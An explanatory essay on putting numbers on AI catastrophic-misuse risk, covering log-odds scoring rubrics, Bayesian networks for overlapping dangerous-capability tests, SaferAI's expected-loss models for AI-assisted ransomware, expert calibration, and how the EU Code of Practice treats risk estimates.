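A company can keep its points rubric, including the score sheet, the addition and the cut-off, and change only how it sets the points. If each point is one deciban, Turing's unit for weight of evidence, the total is the log-odds of a hypothesis, which anyone can convert into a probability. The rubric would have four entries for H, the hypothesis that an AI model gives a novice material help towards a severe harm.

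| Entry | Points |
|---|---|
| Starting score, for a prior of 10% | −9.5 |
| Each pass (likelihood ratio of 3) | +4.8 |
| Each failure (likelihood ratio of 1/2) | −3.0 |
| A test nobody ran | 0 |

A model with one pass and one failure scores −7.7, a probability of just over 14%. If a filter is worth installing when the probability of H is above 5%, the cut-off score is −12.8.

David Spiegelhalter and Robin Knill-Jones provided a model for such a rubric with a clinical scoring system for gastroenterology, in *Statistical and Knowledge-Based Approaches to Clinical Decision-Support Systems* (1984). Their paper also deals with logistic discrimination, now usually known as logistic regression, which can reduce the double counting that simple addition allows. It fits an equation of this form to past cases:

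log-odds of H = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

Each x is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, and each b is the difference in points between the two. Because the regression fits all the b's together, a test that mostly repeats another adds few points of its own.

An AI version would need test results for past models and an independent finding, preferably from a laboratory trial, on whether each model really helped novices. Suppose there are ten helpful models and ten unhelpful ones, and six of the helpful models and two of the unhelpful ones pass a test. The estimated likelihood ratio is 3, but its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.8 to 11, so a pass might not favour H at all. With a hundred models of each kind and the same pass rates, the interval narrows to between 2 and 4.6. If each of those 200 models needed a trial with 153 participants, like the one on models from mid-2025, the evaluator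 would have to recruit about 30,000 people.

Nobody is likely to do that for biological weapons. Even if someone did, the newest models might all pass the test by the time the trials ended, and a pass would then carry almost no weight. For weapons, unlike agent skills and jailbreaks, experts would have to estimate most of the ratios, so the points would be guesses. But each guess would be about a defined quantity, and an evaluator could replace the guesses one at a time as trial results came in.

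### Two tests and a common cause

Logistic regression corrects for overlap without identifying its source, whereas a belief network, or Bayesian network, represents the source explicitly. Each node stands for something uncertain, and an arrow from one node to another means that the second depends directly on the first. Each node has a conditional probability table, which gives its probabilities for every combination of states of the nodes that point to it.

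Suppose a developer runs two tests but worries that poor elicitation, perhaps due to bad prompts, kept them from showing the model's full ability. The network has one node for H, one for the quality of elicitation, and one for each test. Arrows run from H and from elicitation to both tests. The probability of H is 10%, and the probability of poor elicitation is 25% whether or not H is true. Both tests have the same conditional probability table.

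| Elicitation | Chance of a pass if H is true | Chance of a pass if H is false |
|---|---|---|
| Good | 75% | 25% |
| Poor | 15% | 5% |

On average, helpful models pass 60% of the time and unhelpful ones 20%, as in the running example, so a single result has the same weight as before. Two results together may not. If H is true, the probability of two failures is

0.75 × 0.25² + 0.25 × 0.85² = 0.2275

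If H is false, it is

0.75 × 0.75² + 0.25 × 0.95² = 0.6475

The joint likelihood ratio is 0.2275/0.6475, or about 0.35. Treating the failures as independent would give 1/2 × 1/2 = 0.25, which overstates how reassuring the failures are.

| Results | H if the tests were independent | H from the network |
|---|---|---|
| Two passes | 50% | 50% |
| One pass, one failure | 14% | 11% |
| Two failures | 2.7% | 3.8% |
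| Ten failures | 0.01% | 2.8% |

Ten failures reassure the developer about as much as two independent ones would, because poor elicitation could explain all ten. A shared assumption similarly keeps the risk of hidden misalignment from falling below a certain level. Two passes, however, keep their full weight, because in this table a helpful model is three times as likely to pass as an unhelpful one whether elicitation is good or poor. Applying a single discount for overlap to all the results would have wrongly reduced the weight of the passes too.

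The network can also use evidence about the elicitation itself. After both tests come out as failures, the probability of H falls from 3.8% to 1.2% if an outside team confirms that the elicitation was good, and rises to 8.2% if the team finds that it was poor. The later finding changes how much weight the same test results carry, which MYCIN's fixed rules couldn't allow for.

MYCIN's designers turned away from probability partly because a realistic application seemed to need too many numbers. A full table for H, elicitation quality and ten tests would need 4,095 probabilities, but the network needs only 42 because the tests are independent once H and elicitation quality are fixed. *The Promises and Perils of Modelling Medical Reasoning* (1999), a commentary on the original MYCIN method, described causal probabilistic networks, another name for this kind of network, as a rigorous and efficient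 way to propagate uncertainty.

The saving disappears if a node has too many arrows pointing to it. A yes-or-no node that depends on ten others needs a table with 1,024 entries. An ordinary belief network also can't contain loops, so it can't directly represent attackers and defenders who keep reacting to each other. If the developer leaves out a common cause, the network will double count the evidence just as a points rubric would.

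### From test scores to dollars

SaferAI, a research organisation, has built the most detailed public models of this kind for AI risk. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, modelled nine kinds of cyberattack, from amateur phishing to espionage by states. For each, they calculated

expected loss per year = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

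Murray and colleagues divided the chance of a successful attack into steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' tactics. One of their nine models concerns criminal groups of about ten people who use ransomware against small and medium-sized companies. For attacks without AI, they put the chance of getting in at 60%, of running malicious code at 50%, and of gaining administrator privileges at 70%. With six further steps, the chance that an attempt succeeds comes to 6.4%. If ten such groups each make 200 attempts a year and each success causes about $0.8 million in damage, the expected loss is $102 million a year.

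Murray and colleagues reached the figure of ten groups by first assuming that about 200 of roughly 700 ransomware affiliates are groups of the right size. They then estimated that 40% of those groups attack companies of the right size, that 40% of those both steal and encrypt data, and that 29% of those get in through software flaws. Some of the percentages come from security firms' surveys and others are assumptions, so their range for the number of groups is 1 to 40. A reader who thinks a percentage is wrong can change it and recalculate, which isn't possible with a rating of "moderate".

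In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) estimate the effect of AI by asking experts how each factor would change if attackers had a model that could solve a particular benchmark task. The answers form a table from which anyone can look up the risk for a given test score. Each expert gives a lowest plausible value, a highest one, a best guess, and their confidence that the truth lies within the range. The experts then discuss their answers and revise them. A computer draws a value for each factor from the resulting distributions and multiplies these values together, repeating this thousands of times to get a distribution for the total loss.

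Nine human experts did this for the ransomware model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played five imaginary experts for the other eight models, and also made its own estimates for the ransomware model. The table shows those estimates for attackers with the best AI of October 2025. The total also includes ransom payments.

| Factor | 5th percentile | 95th percentile | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups of attackers | 3.7 | 58 | 16 |
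| Attempts per group per year | 71 | 588 | 8 |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 0.44% | 15% | 34 |
| Recovery cost per success | $0.28 million | $1.8 million | 7 |
| Total loss per year | $8.8 million | $1.75 billion | 200 |

The upper end of the interval for the total could be 200 times the lower end. That is about how wide the interval would be if errors in the four factors were unrelated. If one mistaken belief, such as too much faith in AI, pushed all four factors in the same direction, the upper end could be nearly 30,000 times the lower end. The models limit this problem by drawing all the values in a run from the same expert, but that helps only if the experts differ in their faith in AI, and five characters played by one language model may not.

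The estimate is still useful despite its wide interval. The most likely loss is $103 million, but a decision about precautions depends on the average, which the high end of the range raises. If the distribution were a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the average would be about $450 million. A precaution that prevented the whole loss for $5 million a year would be worth buying for any loss in the interval. One that cost $300 million would be worth buying based on the average but not on the most likely value, so it would be worth investigating further before deciding.

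Murray and colleagues recommend against using the exact numbers for decisions yet. The numbers are also out of date, since newer models are more capable than those of October 2025. The researchers included a second setting in which AI solves every benchmark task, and the interval for the same attack in that setting runs from $30 million to $2.9 billion.

### Bands and thresholds

Another approach avoids exact probabilities. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, start from the methods engineers use for nuclear plants and spacecraft, which trace how component failures could combine into an accident. An AI model has no components with published failure rates, so assessors examine its capabilities, knowledge and what it has access to, and trace paths from these to harm. They then place each risk in bands of likelihood and severity, usually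 an order of magnitude wide, record their assumptions, and combine the results in a report card.

One of their formulas, as Murray and colleagues summarise it, is

P(harm) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse, if it exists) × P(harm, if misused)

The formula is coherent because each factor is conditional on the earlier events having occurred. The bands also have numerical limits, which avoids the main fault of a purely verbal scale. But if an assessor knows each factor only to within a tenfold band, the product could lie anywhere in a thousandfold range, and a single band on the report card would hide that uncertainty.

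*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) uses a belief network for a different purpose from SaferAI's models, which follow an attack step by step and produce an expected loss. Its network represents the wider system, including defences, and is meant to estimate the probability that a threat crosses a limit that would trigger an audit or a pause in deployment. The case study is phishing.

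After a workshop with 22 experts, researchers behind both approaches compared them in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026). They report that most current models treat their parameters as independent and that this is rarely justified. An AI that is good at writing malware is probably also good at helping it escape detection. Suppose an attack has nine steps, each with a 50% chance of success on average. If the steps were independent, the attack would succeed 0.2% of the time. If half of all attackers have an AI that gives them a 90% chance at every step, and the other half have one that gives them 10%, the attack succeeds 19% of the time, so ignoring this common cause understates the risk about a hundredfold.

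SaferAI's method deals with this in principle, because experts estimate the chance of each step given success at the previous one. In the example, an attacker who succeeds at the first step probably has the better AI, so the chance of success at the second step is 82%, not 50%. The calculation is right if the experts make that adjustment, which is hard to do when filling in fifty estimates.

The workshop paper suggests using several models with different assumptions, as climate scientists do, and placing more confidence in results that agree. Two models might give different estimates of the annual loss but rank the same precaution as most helpful. This approach seems sensible for choosing between precautions, although agreement means less if the models rely on the same benchmarks and the same few experts.

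### Objections to putting numbers on guesses

Critics of these models object that the numbers are invented, and that a percentage makes a guess look like a measurement. In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, Collman, Rogero and Brewer argue instead that sound engineering requires putting a number on one's uncertainty, "even if that number is itself a guess", and revising it as understanding improves. They work with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which expects superhuman AI to end in disaster, and they think honest estimates would show that AI companies' plans are reckless. They reviewed five companies' safety frameworks from 2023 to early 2025 and found that none provided for estimating any probabilities.

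One can accept that argument without sharing their pessimism. A developer who calls a risk "very low" and releases the model has already judged that the risk is below some level. Writing "between 0.01% and 1%" adds no new guess, and it lets readers see how uncertain the developer is and disagree. Jan Aikins worried in 1976 that rigorous certainty factors would invite disagreement. Murray and colleagues, by contrast, publish their figures so that experts can find where they differ. But people may quote the $103 million and leave out the interval.

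Sensitivity analysis varies each input to see how much the answer moves, which shows which guesses matter to the decision. In the small network, H has a probability of 3.8% after two failures, and a filter would be worth installing if that probability were above 5%. If the chance of poor elicitation were 10% instead of 25%, H would be at 2.3%, and if it were 50%, H would be at 5.6%. The decision changes only when that chance exceeds about 41%, so a team that disagrees about whether it is 15% or 35% doesn't need to settle the disagreement. The prior matters more, since raising it from 10% to 13% is enough to justify the filter. According to the workshop paper, the conclusions of some models shift across the whole plausible range of inputs. In those cases the evidence is too weak to settle the question, which a verbal rating would have hidden.

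Calibration is a harder problem. Experts are calibrated if, for example, events they give a 20% probability happen 20% of the time. Murray and colleagues had no outcomes to compare with the estimates of SaferAI's human experts, so they checked whether experts gave wider ranges when they strayed further from the group. The correlation varied from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another. One expert gave a value for attackers with AI that was only a third of the baseline without it, apparently by overlooking the baseline. Even agreement with the group wouldn't show that an expert was calibrated, because the whole group could be wrong.

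The simulated experts had different faults. Their probabilities were within 6% of the human estimates on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. For state espionage, their estimates implied that AI reduces the expected harm. Murray and colleagues attribute this partly to the language model, which predicted that current tools would hinder skilled attackers and tended to replace wide, lopsided ranges with narrow ones. Narrowing a range can cut off its high end and lower the average, even if nobody thinks the danger has fallen. Using AI to estimate the danger of AI is also circular, especially if later models can infer what the estimates are for.

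Forecasters' standard remedy is to score predictions once the results are known. The Brier score is the square of the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0, and lower is better. Someone who believes an event has a 20% chance expects a score of 0.16 by saying so, 0.18 by saying 5%, and 0.25 by saying 50%, so stating their actual belief gives the best expected score. Nobody can score forecasts of catastrophes, but experts could predict the results of the next trial with novices or the number of ransomware attacks next year. Ten questions would usually expose severe overconfidence, because an expert whose "90%" ranges contain the truth only half the time has about a 1% chance of getting nine or more right. Good scores on such questions wouldn't prove that the same person can judge a catastrophe, but bad ones would be a good reason to widen their ranges.

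Murray and colleagues also tested a reviewer by falsifying three of the twelve probabilities they sent to a cybersecurity expert, who objected to all three. This is mildly encouraging, but a reviewer who caught only half of such errors would still catch all three one time in eight.

### Missing scenarios and the bill

A model can also leave out whole scenarios. Murray and colleagues counted 560 combinations of attacker, target and method in their taxonomy and modelled nine attacks in detail. They chose common and important attacks, so they missed a smaller share of the risk than of the combinations, but the method can't cover an attack that nobody has thought of. Participants in the workshop concluded that many current estimates are effectively lower bounds.

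A lower bound on risk can justify a precaution but can't rule one out. If the modelled attacks alone justify a filter, the missing ones strengthen the case. If they don't, the developer has to estimate what is missing before concluding that the model is safe enough. A verbal rating also has to account for what is missing, as Anthropic recognised when it gave unlisted pathways their own term in its sum. The coherent response is to give that term a numerical range too, however wide.

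Collecting expert estimates can take weeks or months. SaferAI approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. The ransomware model needed 50 estimates from each expert in each of two rounds, with ranges and reasons. All nine models would have needed thousands of human estimates, so SaferAI tried a language model. Once the table is built, a new AI model's benchmark score is enough to update the estimate, but only until models solve the whole benchmark or attackers change their methods.

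Few decisions need a model that large. The network with two tests required ten probabilities, which a developer's staff could discuss in an afternoon. Workshop participants doubted that more complex models were worthwhile with such poor data, because extra detail can give a false sense of accuracy. For a yes-or-no threshold with five conflicting findings, a small network with one or two common causes would probably provide most of the benefit. Its main drawback for a developer may be that outsiders could see the prior.

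### What the EU Code of Practice accepts

As published in July 2025, the European Code of Practice for general-purpose AI doesn't prescribe a formula for estimating risk, whether the open pipeline's geometric mean or any other. Its risk provisions apply to providers of the most advanced models, who are asked to model and estimate systemic risks. They can express an estimate as a risk score, a risk matrix or a probability distribution, in words or in numbers.

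The Code does call for "state of the art" methods, but Jackson and colleagues note that it doesn't define them and that experts haven't agreed on what they are. California's SB 53 puts numbers on the severity of a catastrophe, such as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, but not on the probability a developer may accept. Aviation regulators set both. According to Murray and colleagues, the US Federal Aviation Administration requires that failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing occur less than once in a billion flight hours.

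A European developer can therefore choose between a belief network with published ranges and a matrix that uses words like "unlikely" and "high". The matrix takes less work to produce and is harder to criticise, so most developers will probably prefer it unless the EU's AI Office, which oversees these models, decides that the state of the art includes numerical estimates.
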